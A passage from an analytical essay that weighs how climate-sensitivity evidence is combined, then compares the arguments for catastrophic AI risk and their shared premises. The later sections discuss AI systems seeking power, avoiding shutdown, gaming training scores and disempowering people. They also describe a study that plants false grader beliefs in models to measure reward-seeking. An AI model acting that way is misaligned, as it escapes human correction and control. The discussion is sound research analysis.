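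The second line uses thermometers and measurements of heat in the ocean:

sensitivity = forcing from doubled CO₂ × warming so far ÷ (change in forcing − change in energy imbalance)

The energy imbalance is the rate at which the planet is still gaining heat, mostly in the ocean. Researchers subtract it from the forcing because surface warming has not yet balanced that part. Suppose, in round figures, that doubling carbon dioxide imposes a forcing of 4 watts per square meter, and that the planet has warmed by 1°C while forcing has risen by 2.2 watts per square meter and the imbalance by 0.6. The sensitivity is then 4 ÷ (2.2 − 0.6), or 2.5°C. If aerosols have had a stronger cooling effect, so that forcing has risen by only 1.4, the sensitivity is 5°C. Uncertainty about aerosols therefore makes it hard to set an upper limit on sensitivity this way.

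The formula also assumes that the planet will go on shedding as much heat per degree of warming as it has so far. That is doubtful, because the parts of the ocean that have warmed least are ones where warming would reduce low cloud. To correct for this, researchers ran six atmosphere models with the observed sea temperatures and compared the results with the same models' results after carbon dioxide quadrupled. In all six, which came from only four centers, the simulated planet shed less heat per degree after the quadrupling, by 0.3 to 1.0 watts per square meter. A correction based on these results raises the sensitivity that best fits the historical record from 2.5 to 3.8°C.

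The third line of evidence comes from past climates. About 20,000 years ago, at the coldest point of the last ice age, the planet was 3 to 7°C colder than in preindustrial times. Scientists know that period's greenhouse gas levels well from air bubbles trapped in ancient ice, but they are less sure how much the ice sheets and dust contributed to the cooling. The best-fitting sensitivity is about 2.5°C. A period about 3 million years ago was 1 to 5°C warmer than preindustrial times and gives a sensitivity of about 3.2°C. The main difficulty for that period is the carbon dioxide level, which scientists must infer from chemical traces in sediments. An error about the ice sheets would have little effect on the estimate from the warm period, so the two periods together provide stronger evidence than either does alone.

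Sherwood and colleagues also studied a rapid warming 56 million years ago but left it out of the final calculation. They worried that feedbacks had worked differently because Earth was so different then. They also thought the temperature and carbon dioxide estimates for that period probably shared errors with those from 3 million years ago, because both rely on similar chemical traces.

### Multiplying the likelihoods

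For each possible sensitivity, Sherwood and colleagues multiplied three quantities. In slightly simplified form:

P(sensitivity | all evidence) ∝ P(sensitivity | feedback evidence) × P(historical record | sensitivity) × P(past climates | sensitivity)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and a final step scales the results so the probabilities add up to 1. The lines of evidence don't need to give the same range. If one shows that sensitivity is above 3°C and another shows that it is between 0 and 4°C, together they imply that it is between 3 and 4°C.

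An invented example shows why the combined range can be much narrower than any of the separate ones. Suppose sensitivity must be 1.5, 3 or 5°C, each equally probable at first, and the evidence from each line is five times as probable at 3°C as at 1.5°C, and 2.5 times as probable at 3°C as at 5°C. One line alone raises the probability of 3°C to about 63%, while three independent lines raise it to 93%. If two of the three always had the same errors, they would count as one line, and the probability would be 83%.

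The real calculation gave a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9°C, compared with the IPCC's 2013 likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. Most of the firm progress was in showing that low values are unlikely. For sensitivity to be 1.5°C or less, clouds would have to weaken warming, contrary to satellite studies and fine-scale simulations. Aerosols would also have to have barely cooled the planet, or the ocean's present warming pattern would have to last much longer than scientists expect. And past climates would have to have changed less than reconstructions show, or have been unusual in some other way.

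A sensitivity above 4.5°C would also require errors in all three lines of evidence, but those errors are easier to imagine. The historical record is the weakest evidence against high values. The last ice age is the strongest, since a very sensitive planet should have been colder then than it was.

To see how much they depended on each line, Sherwood and colleagues removed them one at a time.

| Evidence used | 66% range | 90% range |
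|---|---|---|
| All three lines | 2.6–3.9°C | 2.3–4.7°C |
| Without feedback physics | 2.4–4.1°C | 2.0–5.2°C |
| Without the historical record | 2.3–3.7°C | 2.0–4.6°C |
| Without the past warm period | 2.5–4.0°C | 2.2–5.1°C |
| Without past cold periods | 2.6–4.1°C | 2.3–5.1°C |
| Without any past climates | 2.6–4.6°C | 2.2–6.4°C |
| All three lines, different starting assumption | 2.8–4.5°C | 2.4–5.7°C |

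The last row concerns the probabilities that researchers assign before looking at the evidence. The main calculation treated all strengths of each feedback as equally probable, which makes very high sensitivities improbable from the start. The alternative treated all sensitivities up to 20°C as equally probable. This is less neutral than it sounds, because it requires assuming that feedbacks tend to cancel one another, so that learning about sea ice would change what we expect of clouds. Sherwood and colleagues saw no reason to believe this. Still, the choice between them moves the top of the 66% range by 0.6°C, about as much as dropping all the evidence from past climates.

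### What the lines still share

Multiplying likelihoods is correct only if the lines of evidence are independent in Annan and Hargreaves's sense, meaning that someone who knew the true sensitivity would learn nothing about the errors in one line from the errors in another. Annan and Hargreaves were on the author team, which looked for mistakes that could break this condition.

Some shared mistakes do little harm because they push the estimates in opposite directions. Particles from human pollution have offset some of the warming since the nineteenth century, whereas dust added to the cooling of the ice age. If scientists overestimate how strongly both kinds of particle cool the planet, their estimate of climate sensitivity will be too high when based on the historical record and too low when based on the ice age. Treating the two lines of evidence as independent then makes the combined range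 wider than necessary.

General circulation models are a more obvious source of shared error, since all three lines of evidence use them. The models help convert cloud measurements into feedback estimates, correct for the pattern of ocean warming, and estimate how ice sheets affected the ice-age atmosphere. Sherwood and colleagues reply that these uses depend on different parts of the models. If errors in cloud physics were distorting both the feedbacks and the ocean correction, models with unusual values for one should tend to have unusual values for the other. The available results show no such tendency, although this comparison can only reveal errors that vary from model to model.

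Sherwood and colleagues found one shared uncertainty that could bias two lines of evidence in the same direction. Both the correction to the historical record and part of the cloud estimate assume that the eastern Pacific will eventually catch up with warming elsewhere. If carbon dioxide is producing the present warming pattern, the pattern may last, in which case both estimates of sensitivity would be too high. To test this, they assumed that half the variance in the ocean correction came from an error that also affected the feedback estimate. The 90% range from the two lines widened only from 2.2–6.9°C to 2.1–7.4°C, because each line's separate errors were much larger than the shared one. However, the test allowed the shared error to go in either direction, while the concern is that both estimates are too high.

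Evidence from outside the models gives some support to their projection for the Pacific. Forster and colleagues report that chemical traces in sediments suggest the temperature difference between the western and eastern Pacific was smaller in the warm period 3 million years ago. They have medium confidence that the present pattern is temporary, but low confidence that it will reverse this century.

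Removing whole lines of evidence is a harsher test than modeling one shared error. If two lines duplicated each other, dropping one would remove the double counting, so the table also limits how much dependence between any two lines could distort the result. It doesn't limit the effect of a mistake common to all three. Sherwood and colleagues considered this possibility and thought a large unknown feedback would have shown up somewhere in the historical or ancient record, unless another unexpected effect had hidden it.

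### How the IPCC reached its range

The IPCC's likely range for ECS of 2.5 to 4°C comes from similar reasoning. Forster and colleagues assessed feedback physics, the historical record and past climates, and added emergent constraints as a fourth line of evidence. For the historical record and past climates, the IPCC stated one-sided limits, such as a value that ECS very probably exceeds, instead of a complete estimate. Warming so far can show that ECS is not very low, but it can't show by itself that ECS is not very high, because feedbacks may change as the pattern of ocean surface temperatures changes.

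The models in CMIP's sixth phase had ECS values from 1.8 to 5.6°C. The IPCC largely used the other evidence to judge these models, rather than taking its own range from them. Some of the most sensitive models simulate recent warming and past climates less well, and some of the least sensitive also simulate past climates less well. The IPCC could therefore narrow its range in 2021 even though the models' range had widened. All the lines of evidence help rule out an ECS below 1.5°C, but none of them excludes a value above 5°C.

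The IPCC's range is also close to Sherwood and colleagues' 66% range for ECS itself, 2.6 to 4.1°C. The match is not independent confirmation, because the IPCC's authors worked from much the same evidence. Four of them, including Piers Forster, who helped lead the chapter, also co-wrote the 2020 assessment.

### Emergent constraints

*Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers use an emergent constraint. They fit a line through the models' values of an observable quantity, X, and a future quantity, Y. They then measure X in the real world and use the line to estimate Y.

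The best-established case is the feedback from melting snow, which strengthens warming each spring and also over decades as the climate warms. Models disagree nearly threefold about the strength of the long-term feedback. But models with a strong spring feedback also have a strong long-term one, and this relationship has held in three generations of models. Satellites can measure the spring feedback, so scientists can tell which models are likely to have the long-term one wrong. The reason for the relationship is also clear, since both feedbacks involve the same snow and sunlight.

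Constraints on ECS are less secure because ECS depends on many feedbacks at once. Sherwood and colleagues recalculated 17 of these constraints with one method and a common set of models. The central estimates all fell between 2.8 and 4.2°C and averaged 3.6°C. This agreement is weaker evidence than 17 independent results would be, because the estimates came from the same models and 12 of the constraints concerned clouds or humidity.

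In an earlier study, Peter Caldwell and colleagues found that four of five constraints identified in older models did not predict sensitivity in the next generation. A few dozen models can each produce thousands of quantities, so some will match sensitivity by luck. Researchers may also choose the version of a quantity that gives the best match, without meaning to mislead anyone.

Chance correlations are more common when models are related. A correlation of 0.5 across 30 unrelated models would arise by chance about once in 200 tries, but about once in five if the 30 models amount to eight independent ones. Although the measurement of X comes from the real world, the line that connects it to Y comes entirely from the ensemble, along with any error the models share, as in the earlier case of the Pacific warming pattern.

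Sherwood and colleagues therefore left emergent constraints out of their main calculation. As a test, they added all 17 constraints as a single piece of evidence, with a margin of error about 40% wider than that of the feedback evidence. This raised the 66% range by only 0.1°C, to 2.7–4.0°C. The IPCC counted emergent constraints as a line of evidence, so its assessment depends somewhat more on the ensemble.

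### Testing published projections

Scientists have also checked old projections against later temperatures. In *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with observations through the end of 2017. They found 14 of the 17 consistent with the observations after allowing for wrong assumptions about future forcing.

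This is good evidence that the models respond to greenhouse gases about as strongly as the real planet has so far. But the 17 are not independent successes, since later models descend from earlier ones. Luck also played a part. J. S. Sawyer's 1972 projection was one of the most accurate, and RealClimate calls its accuracy "somewhat fortuitous".

The score is much weaker evidence about ECS, because strong aerosol cooling or a slow-warming ocean can hide a model's high sensitivity for decades. When Sherwood and colleagues used only the historical record, starting with all sensitivities up to 20°C equally probable, the 90% range ran from 2.8 to 18.6°C. Most of that range is implausible, but for reasons other than the temperature record. The test also doesn't cover the newest models, some of which warm faster than the older ones.

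### Recent warming and the 2025 dispute

Earth has been gaining heat faster. Forster and colleagues put the average energy imbalance at 0.50 watts per square meter for 1971 to 2006 and 0.79 for 2006 to 2018. In the historical formula, a larger imbalance implies a higher sensitivity if everything else stays the same. With the round figures used earlier, raising the imbalance from 0.6 to 0.8 raises sensitivity from 2.5 to about 2.9°C. But the forcing may also have increased, because cleaner air reduces aerosol cooling. That would explain a larger imbalance without a more sensitive climate.

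In 2025 Gunnar Myhre and colleagues reported that models with low sensitivity have trouble reproducing the rise in Earth's energy imbalance that satellites have measured since 2001. This counts against the bottom of the IPCC's range, although the argument depends on a relationship across models, as an emergent constraint does. James Hansen and colleagues argued that year for an ECS of about 4.5°C, partly because they think aerosols have been offsetting more warming than the IPCC estimates. The IPCC has not yet reassessed its range.

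Other critics think the models are too sensitive. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a review by five researchers, John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. They argued that the models' sensitivities vary too widely to offer much guidance, and that estimates based on historical data are lower. They also argued that models have generally simulated too much warming in recent decades, both at the surface and higher in the atmosphere. In a response of over 400 pages, organized by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, more than 85 scientists accused the five of citing research selectively and misrepresenting it.

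The complaint about the spread is accurate, but it doesn't apply to the IPCC's range, which isn't based on the spread. The complaint about excess warming is right for some models and some places, including the air high above the tropics. As a general claim about surface warming, it fits poorly with the track record of projections published up to 2007.

The critics' strongest objection concerns the historical estimates, which are indeed lower, at about 2.5°C in Sherwood and colleagues' calculation before the ocean correction. Whether to accept the lower figure depends on whether the present pattern of ocean warming lasts. If it does, the critics will have been more accurate on this point than most models. Even then, the evidence from feedbacks and past climates would fit poorly with a sensitivity below 2°C.

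### Choosing a policy with several credible models

Governments have to act before scientists settle such questions. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) argues against choosing one theory when the available evidence fits several. That would count against basing climate policy on one combined projection, such as the warming that follows from an ECS of 3°C. Manski studies partial identification, which means working out what researchers can conclude from data and believable assumptions when these don't lead to a single answer. The result is often a range. He thinks researchers should report the range and look for policies that make sense across it, and he criticizes exact predictions that rest on weak assumptions as "incredible certitude".

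Climate policy is one of Manski's examples. Cutting emissions moderately costs less now, while cutting them aggressively prevents more damage later, and the better choice depends on how much the planet warms. One way to choose without assigning probabilities to the models is to calculate each policy's regret under each model, which is how much worse the policy would do than the best policy if that model were right. The decision maker then picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The costs in this table are invented and include both the cost of cutting emissions and the cost of climate damage.

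| Policy | Cost if the low-sensitivity model is right | Cost if the middle model is right | Cost if the high-sensitivity model is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate cuts | 3 | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| Aggressive cuts | 5 | 5.8 | 7 | 2 |

A government that looked only at the middle model would choose moderate cuts, but one that considered all three and wanted to limit its regret would choose aggressive cuts, because moderate cuts turn out much worse if sensitivity is high. With different costs, limiting regret could favor moderate cuts.

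This approach avoids one of the main problems with agreement, because ten copies of a model add nothing to the set of possibilities and so can't make a result look more certain than it is. But the rule is very sensitive to which models count as credible. Adding one extreme model could change the decision, and an ensemble of opportunity may leave out a possibility that matters. Deciding what belongs in the set still requires evidence from outside the models. Evidence from the ice age, for example, is a reason to doubt a model with an ECS of 5.6°C, however the government plans to use it.

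## What are the arguments for AI risk, and which premises do they share?

The case for catastrophic risk from AI consists mostly of arguments, not simulations. As with an ensemble of climate models, the question is how much their agreement adds when they have a lot in common. The answer depends on exactly what the arguments conclude, because they can agree on one hypothesis and disagree on another. The usual claim is that advanced AI could cause human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Even someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can agree with this, and people who argue about AI risk mostly disagree about how large the chance is. An argument for one of the two outcomes also may not support the other.

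### Many goals give reasons to seek power

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves and acquire resources, because survival and resources are useful for almost any goal. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) called this idea instrumental convergence and combined it with the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If both claims are right, we could infer little about a system's final goals from its intelligence, but we could still expect it to seek power.

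Joseph Carlsmith developed this into a complete argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). In outline, it says that by 2070:

1. People will be able to build, at a feasible cost, very capable AI systems that plan and pursue goals.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. It will be much harder to build systems with the goals people intend than to build systems that lack those goals but still look attractive to use.
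4. Some systems with unintended goals will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will go as far as disempowering all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true, so the probability of the conclusion is the product of these estimates. Six premises at 80% each would give the conclusion a probability of about 26%.

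Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that even if power would be useful to many AI systems, it doesn't follow that they will pursue it. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument must also show that AI systems will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, which is a stronger claim still.

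A defender can reply that Thorstad's restraint comes from other values, which developers may fail to give AI systems. Tarsney (2025) argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that if agents tend to seek power by default, developers can hardly be extremely confident, before deploying a new system, that training has removed the tendency. This is a good reason not to be sure that AI is safe, but not yet a reason to think that catastrophe is likely. Tarsney doesn't claim that it is, partly because it's unclear how hard it will be to give AI systems the right goals.

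### Training rewards scores, not the aims behind them

Developers train an AI system by adjusting it to score higher on some measure of success, but a system can score well without doing what they want. Thorstad describes an agent that was scored on how few unwatered tomatoes it could see and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another system was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its score depended on the height of the red block's top, so it stood the red block on end instead.

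Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, has argued that this kind of gap could cost people control of the future even without a sudden leap in AI. The argument runs roughly as follows, with the later steps taken from the summary by Richard Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*:

1. Developers train AI systems on things they can measure, such as profit or people's approval.
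2. As the systems become more capable, their decisions become too complex for people to understand or give useful feedback on.
3. Companies and countries that slow down to fix this fall behind those that don't.
4. AI systems therefore come to control most of the world's resources and use them for things that people don't value.

Thorstad thinks that examples such as the tomato agent depend on very simple systems. A system that understands what people mean is less likely to exploit a badly worded instruction. Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumors to speed up its experiments. Thorstad put this plan to the language model GPT-4o, which rejected it and gave sensible moral reasons.

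That is a fair objection to stories in which a highly intelligent machine takes orders literally. It is weaker against Christiano's argument, which concerns decisions that people can't judge. Anyone can see that giving everyone cancer is wrong, so a system trained on people's approval should learn to give that answer. Thorstad's test shows that the model can give the approved answer to an easy question, but not how it would act when nobody could check.

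### Competition gradually displaces human control

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control without any hostile AI system or any single breakthrough. In simplified form:

1. AI systems become better or cheaper than people at more and more of the work that keeps economies, governments and cultures running.
2. Organizations that keep people in those roles lose out to organizations that don't.
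3. Institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they serve people less as this need fades.
4. People can't agree on how to reverse the change, and lose their influence for good.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version of this path, which ends with people unable to afford what they need to survive because they can no longer find paid work.

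Katja Grace and Nathan Young give an objection in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024), a list from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. People already own software that is far better than they are at many tasks, and it hasn't disempowered them. They also live alongside companies far more competent than any individual. People could keep track of which AI systems deserve trust and make the systems compete for their business.

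But customers have power over companies because they can withhold their money, and most people get that money by working. If AI takes over the work, that power shrinks when people need it most. The strength of this reply depends on whether votes, savings and property rights would keep protecting people whose labor nobody needs. Retired people and citizens of oil-rich states are among the precedents, but in those cases other people still do the work and hold the weapons.

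### People misuse powerful systems

A catastrophe might also happen because AI systems do exactly what someone tells them to do:

1. Some technologies could kill nearly everyone or let a small group rule permanently.
2. AI makes such technologies quicker to develop and available to more people.
3. Someone uses one of them, and nobody manages to stop it.

AI Impacts' *Is AI an existential risk to humanity?* explains how AI might help terrorist groups overcome their shortage of talent. These groups can recruit only from the tiny share of skilled people who agree with them, but they would no longer need those people if they could buy skilled work from AI systems.

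Adamczewski (2019) notes in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* that the harms described in this argument are rarely existential. For example, an attack that killed a hundred million people would be horrifying but would still leave most of humanity alive. It's also unclear why the argument applies to AI rather than to any powerful technology.

Ngo describes a dictatorship in which AI does the surveillance and enforcement, an outcome that could be permanent without killing everyone. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. A dictator who replaced them with AI might never fall. This answers the objection about scale, but it changes the conclusion, because some people would still control the future.

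### What the arguments have in common

The table compares what each argument requires. "Helps" means that the argument works without the premise but is stronger with it.

| Premise | Power-seeking | Scores, not aims | Competition | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches or surpasses people | At planning, strategy and other routes to power | At most economically important work | At most economically important work | At some dangerous tasks |
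| Capabilities grow very rapidly | Helps | Helps | Not needed, but growth must continue | Helps |
| AI systems are goal-directed | Needed | Needed in a weak sense | Not needed | Not needed |
| Their goals differ from those people intended | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| People go on using AI despite the danger | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Correction is weak: people don't fix problems in time | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
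| What happens if the argument is right | AI systems take control from people | AI systems end up controlling most resources | People lose influence over their own institutions | A weapon causes extinction, or a few people rule permanently |

The arguments about power-seeking and about scores overlap most. Both depend on AI systems having the wrong goals, so a method that reliably gave systems the right goals would undermine both. That method would not prevent misuse, and might make it easier, because a system that does what its user wants is more useful to a user who wants to kill people.

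None of the four arguments strictly needs very rapid growth, but the argument from competition does need progress to continue for a long time. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), accounts of gradual disempowerment all assume that progress in AI will be uninterrupted. If progress stalled for a long time after AI had taken over some jobs but not most, people would keep much of their influence.

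All four arguments assume that correction will be weak, and critics have challenged this premise. Adamczewski points out in a summary that if AI improves gradually, weaker systems should reveal the problem while people can still deal with it. One commenter replied that people may see the problem early and still not know how to fix it. They may also keep using the system because it does what they want well enough at that stage.

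But "weak correction" covers four different premises. Developers can stop a power-seeking system only if they notice what it is doing and shut it down. People can correct a system trained on the wrong scores only if they find a way to judge decisions too complex for them to follow. Stopping the slide that Kulveit and colleagues describe requires rival companies and governments to agree to hold back. Stopping misuse requires someone to find the attackers. People might succeed at one of these and fail at the others.

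"Goal-directed" can also mean different things. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace doubts that the goal-directedness companies will pay for would give a system a zealous drive to control the universe. A system that keeps trying until it books a flight is goal-directed, but that doesn't mean it would try to take control of the airline. If two arguments use the word in different senses, evidence for one doesn't support the other.

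### Several routes to catastrophe, or several reasons for one claim

The four arguments are mostly disjunctive because they describe different routes to catastrophe. More routes make catastrophe more likely, but not in the way that agreement among climate models makes a result more likely. Climate models that agree all support the same claim, such as that ECS exceeds 2°C, whereas evidence that terrorists will misuse AI gives us no reason to think that AI systems will seek power.

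How much the routes add up to depends on whether they share a premise. Suppose there are three independent routes to catastrophe, each with a probability of 10%. The chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

Now suppose instead that all three routes need one premise, which has a probability of 50%, and that each route has a 20% chance if the premise is true. Each route still has a probability of 10% overall, and the chance of at least one is

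0.5 × (1 − 0.8³) ≈ 24%

The two totals are close, but they respond very differently to new evidence. If researchers refute one of the independent routes, the total falls from 27% to 19%. If they refute the shared premise, the total falls from 24% to zero, and if they confirm it, the total doubles to 49%. Adding routes also raises the total less when they share a premise. Ten routes at 10% each would give 65% if they were independent and about 45% if they shared the premise, and adding more routes could never raise the shared-premise total above 50%.

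When several arguments support one claim, their agreement can strengthen the case for it. Suppose someone gives a 20% probability to the claim that advanced AI systems will seek power over people, then hears three arguments for it, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the arguments are independent in the way the climate examples required, the ratios multiply to 8 and the probability rises to 67%. If they are one argument in three forms, the combined ratio is 2 and the probability rises to 33%.

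Grace and Young's list shows how hard it is to tell which case applies. According to a footnote, the ten arguments often don't point to independent scenarios or use independent evidence, and some describe the same path to the same catastrophe using different concepts. When the list appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, readers discussed how to ask people about each argument's strength. One commenter advised against asking for likelihood ratios because the ratios are not conditionally independent. Multiplying ten of them would therefore give a large number that is a poor measure of the arguments' combined strength.

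### Is power-seeking a robust theorem?

The claim about power-seeking is also the one researchers have tried to prove mathematically, in several different models. It is therefore a candidate for what Levins called a robust theorem, a result that holds across models that share a core assumption but simplify everything else differently.

The best-known proof is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021). It represents the world as a set of states, each with a reward. An agent moves between states to collect as much reward as possible over time. In the main example, the agent starts between two rooms and can enter either room or go to a state in which it is permanently shut down.

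Here, a state's power means the average reward that the best possible plan would collect from there, across many different ways of assigning rewards. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is shut down gets the reward of that one state, which averages 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states can stay in the better one, whose reward averages 2/3. With nine states to choose from, the average would be 0.9. The agent therefore has more power when it has more options, and shutdown leaves it with the fewest.

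The theorem applies to any assignment of rewards, not only to random numbers between 0 and 1. If we rearrange the rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many arrangements will favor entering a room as will favor shutdown. In that sense, "most" goals give an agent a reason to avoid being shut down.

The model above assumes that the agent sees everything and plans perfectly. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, later found that neither condition is necessary. The agent's decision-making only has to be retargetable, meaning that someone could point it at different outcomes by changing a setting such as its goal. Tarsney used decision trees, in which the agent cares only about final outcomes and can value them in any way. He also found that power is useful for most goals, but in many situations we can't tell which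 option gives an agent the most power without knowing what the agent wants. The result is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow reached a more skeptical conclusion from a similar starting point. He asked what a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires would be likely to choose. In a single decision between two options, it is equally likely to prefer either, even if one offers much more power. Biases appear only in more complicated decisions. Suppose the agent sees one of ten prizes each day and can take it or wait for the next. The first prize has only a one in ten chance of being its favorite, so the agent will usually wait on the first day.

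Gallow found three such biases: toward leaving less to chance, preserving one's own desires, and keeping more choices for later. He found no general bias toward survival or acquiring resources. A preference for more choices is not the same as a wish to stay alive. It would favor a round of Russian roulette that leads to further choices if the agent survives over a safe option that leaves no further choices. It is also unclear whether an agent would have more choices in a world without people, since other agents tend to create decisions for it to make. Philosophers also dispute the bias toward preserving desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

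One result that does recur in these models is that, other things being equal, an agent whose goals are chosen without bias will tend to keep its options open. This is a reasonable candidate for a robust theorem, but it is much weaker than the claim that AI systems will disempower humanity. It also depends on how the models assign goals. Developers train real AI systems for particular tasks rather than giving them random goals, and as Gallow notes, such a system may well be more likely to want to perform those tasks than any of the countless other things it could want. Levins's two models of animal populations agreed because they shared an unintended assumption, and these proofs may have a similar weakness.

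Thorstad shows that the theorem also depends on how researchers model the states. Suppose they replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favor going there, which would imply that developers could make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. If that sounds absurd because an agent would regard all those states as much the same, then the number of states was already a poor guide to what the agent would do about shutdown.

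Turner has since criticized several arguments for AI risk. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) argues that rewards in modern training adjust a system's internal settings, and that the trained system doesn't necessarily seek them. If so, a theorem about agents that maximize reward may have little bearing on the systems developers produce.

### Why the arguments have multiplied and changed

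Ngo counted at least six arguments for AI risk in 2019, after a conference where people gave very different reasons for working on AI safety. Someone could accept any one of them without the others. Three were about systems that maximize the wrong thing, the difficulty of giving a system any chosen goal, and a gradual economic takeover. The others were that no human can safely hold absolute power, that people might misuse AI, and that anything with such large effects deserves attention.

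Ngo wrote that more arguments for a claim usually make it more likely to be true, but that weak arguments are easy to invent. If a field's conclusion stays the same while its reasons change, that is a warning sign of motivated reasoning, though Ngo considered it only weak evidence and gave a counterexample, credited to Beth Barnes. In the 1930s, people could have worried that nuclear weapons would be used on purpose, go off by accident, start an unexpectedly large chain reaction or destabilize politics. They would have been right to worry even though they disagreed about the reasons.

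Ngo originally listed six arguments. He later came to see the three about wrong goals and economic takeover, and the strongest version of the argument from large effects, as parts of a single argument: people control the world because of their intelligence, so more intelligent machines could take control from them.

Adamczewski traced how the arguments for AI risk had shifted. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* concluded that catastrophe was likely, and assumed a sudden jump in AI capabilities. This assumption explained how a single system could overpower everyone else, why people couldn't learn from their mistakes, and how a system could hide its aims until it was too late to stop it. Christiano and Grace dropped the assumption but still attributed the risk to AI systems with the wrong goals. Other people didn't rely on wrong goals either, and wrote about misuse, war between great powers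 and the erosion of values through competition. Adamczewski found that the newer arguments were generally less detailed.

Some of this shift may be less suspicious than it looks. Participants in the early discussions have said they had many of the supposedly new arguments from the start, but only one was written up at length. One reader of Adamczewski's post also thought that many people who had prepared for a sudden jump never believed it was likely, only likely enough to prepare for. On this reader's account, they hadn't changed their minds when they later stressed something else.

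How much a change in the arguments counts against the conclusion depends on its likelihood ratio. People revise their reasons in healthy fields too, especially when the technology they study is changing quickly. Suppose such a shift had a probability of 0.8 if the danger is not real and 0.6 if it is. Someone who gave the danger a 20% chance of being real should then lower that to about 16%. These numbers are invented, but the shift would be strong evidence only if the ratio between the two probabilities were much larger.

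### Did people find the arguments separately?

A more serious worry is that people who already believe in AI risk look for arguments for it and stop when they find some. If they would come up with ten plausible arguments whether or not the danger was real, the existence of ten arguments has a likelihood ratio of 1 and isn't evidence of danger. The list would be like an ensemble of opportunity, except that its contributors also want a particular result. Expert opinion is one of the ten arguments in Grace and Young's list, and it has the same problem if the experts hold their opinions because of the other nine.

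If people with different backgrounds and no stake in the conclusion that AI is dangerous reached it independently, their agreement would be harder to explain by a shared wish to believe it. Burden et al. (2023) find early versions of the worry in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* and Isaac Asimov's stories about robots. Turner and colleagues mention Marvin Minsky, who imagined that a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis might turn the planet into computers.

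These examples show that the worry is older than today's AI safety community, but not that it is correct. Stories about creations that escape their creators are popular, and people would probably have written them whether or not AI was going to be dangerous. Later writers had also read the earlier ones. Ngo thought that most of the six arguments originated in or built on the one that Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky made when they founded the field, so they aren't separate discoveries.

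The argument from competition is more likely to have a separate origin. Kulveit and colleagues build partly on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. Grace and Young cite Robin Hanson as having discussed competition favorably in 2001. Hanson rejects the idea of a sudden jump in AI capabilities, so his view is harder to dismiss as a by-product of the older argument. Fear of misuse also has an obvious source outside AI, in the history of weapons.

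A search for arguments is more credible if it sometimes produces unwelcome results, as the work on power-seeking has. Gallow looked for a version of instrumental convergence that would support Bostrom's conclusion and mostly didn't find one, and Turner came to reject arguments that others in the field rely on. This is a reason to take the surviving result about keeping options open more seriously than if it were simply one of ten arguments on a list. The arguments about competition and misuse are the most likely to have separate origins, but their conclusions also differ most from the power-seeking argument's. Their separate origins are therefore a reason to take each danger seriously, but do little to confirm that AI systems will seek power.

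## Do experiments and forecasts give AI risk the kind of support that climate claims have?

The proofs about power-seeking concern idealized agents with randomly assigned goals, so experiments are needed to show what training does to a real AI system. Both theory and experiments are available on reward-seeking. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts at tasks. A reward-seeking model does what it believes the grader will score highly, even when it believes that users or developers want something else. If training produces such models, that supports the premise that AI systems will have goals people didn't intend, which the arguments about power-seeking and about scores both rely on.

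### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that pursues a high score and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by training two copies of a model to hold opposite false beliefs, using thousands of invented news articles, memos and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one way of writing code and the users prefer another; in the other copy's documents, the two are swapped. Both copies then do the same programming tasks. If each copy writes code the way it believes the grader rewards, its beliefs about the grader are affecting what it does.

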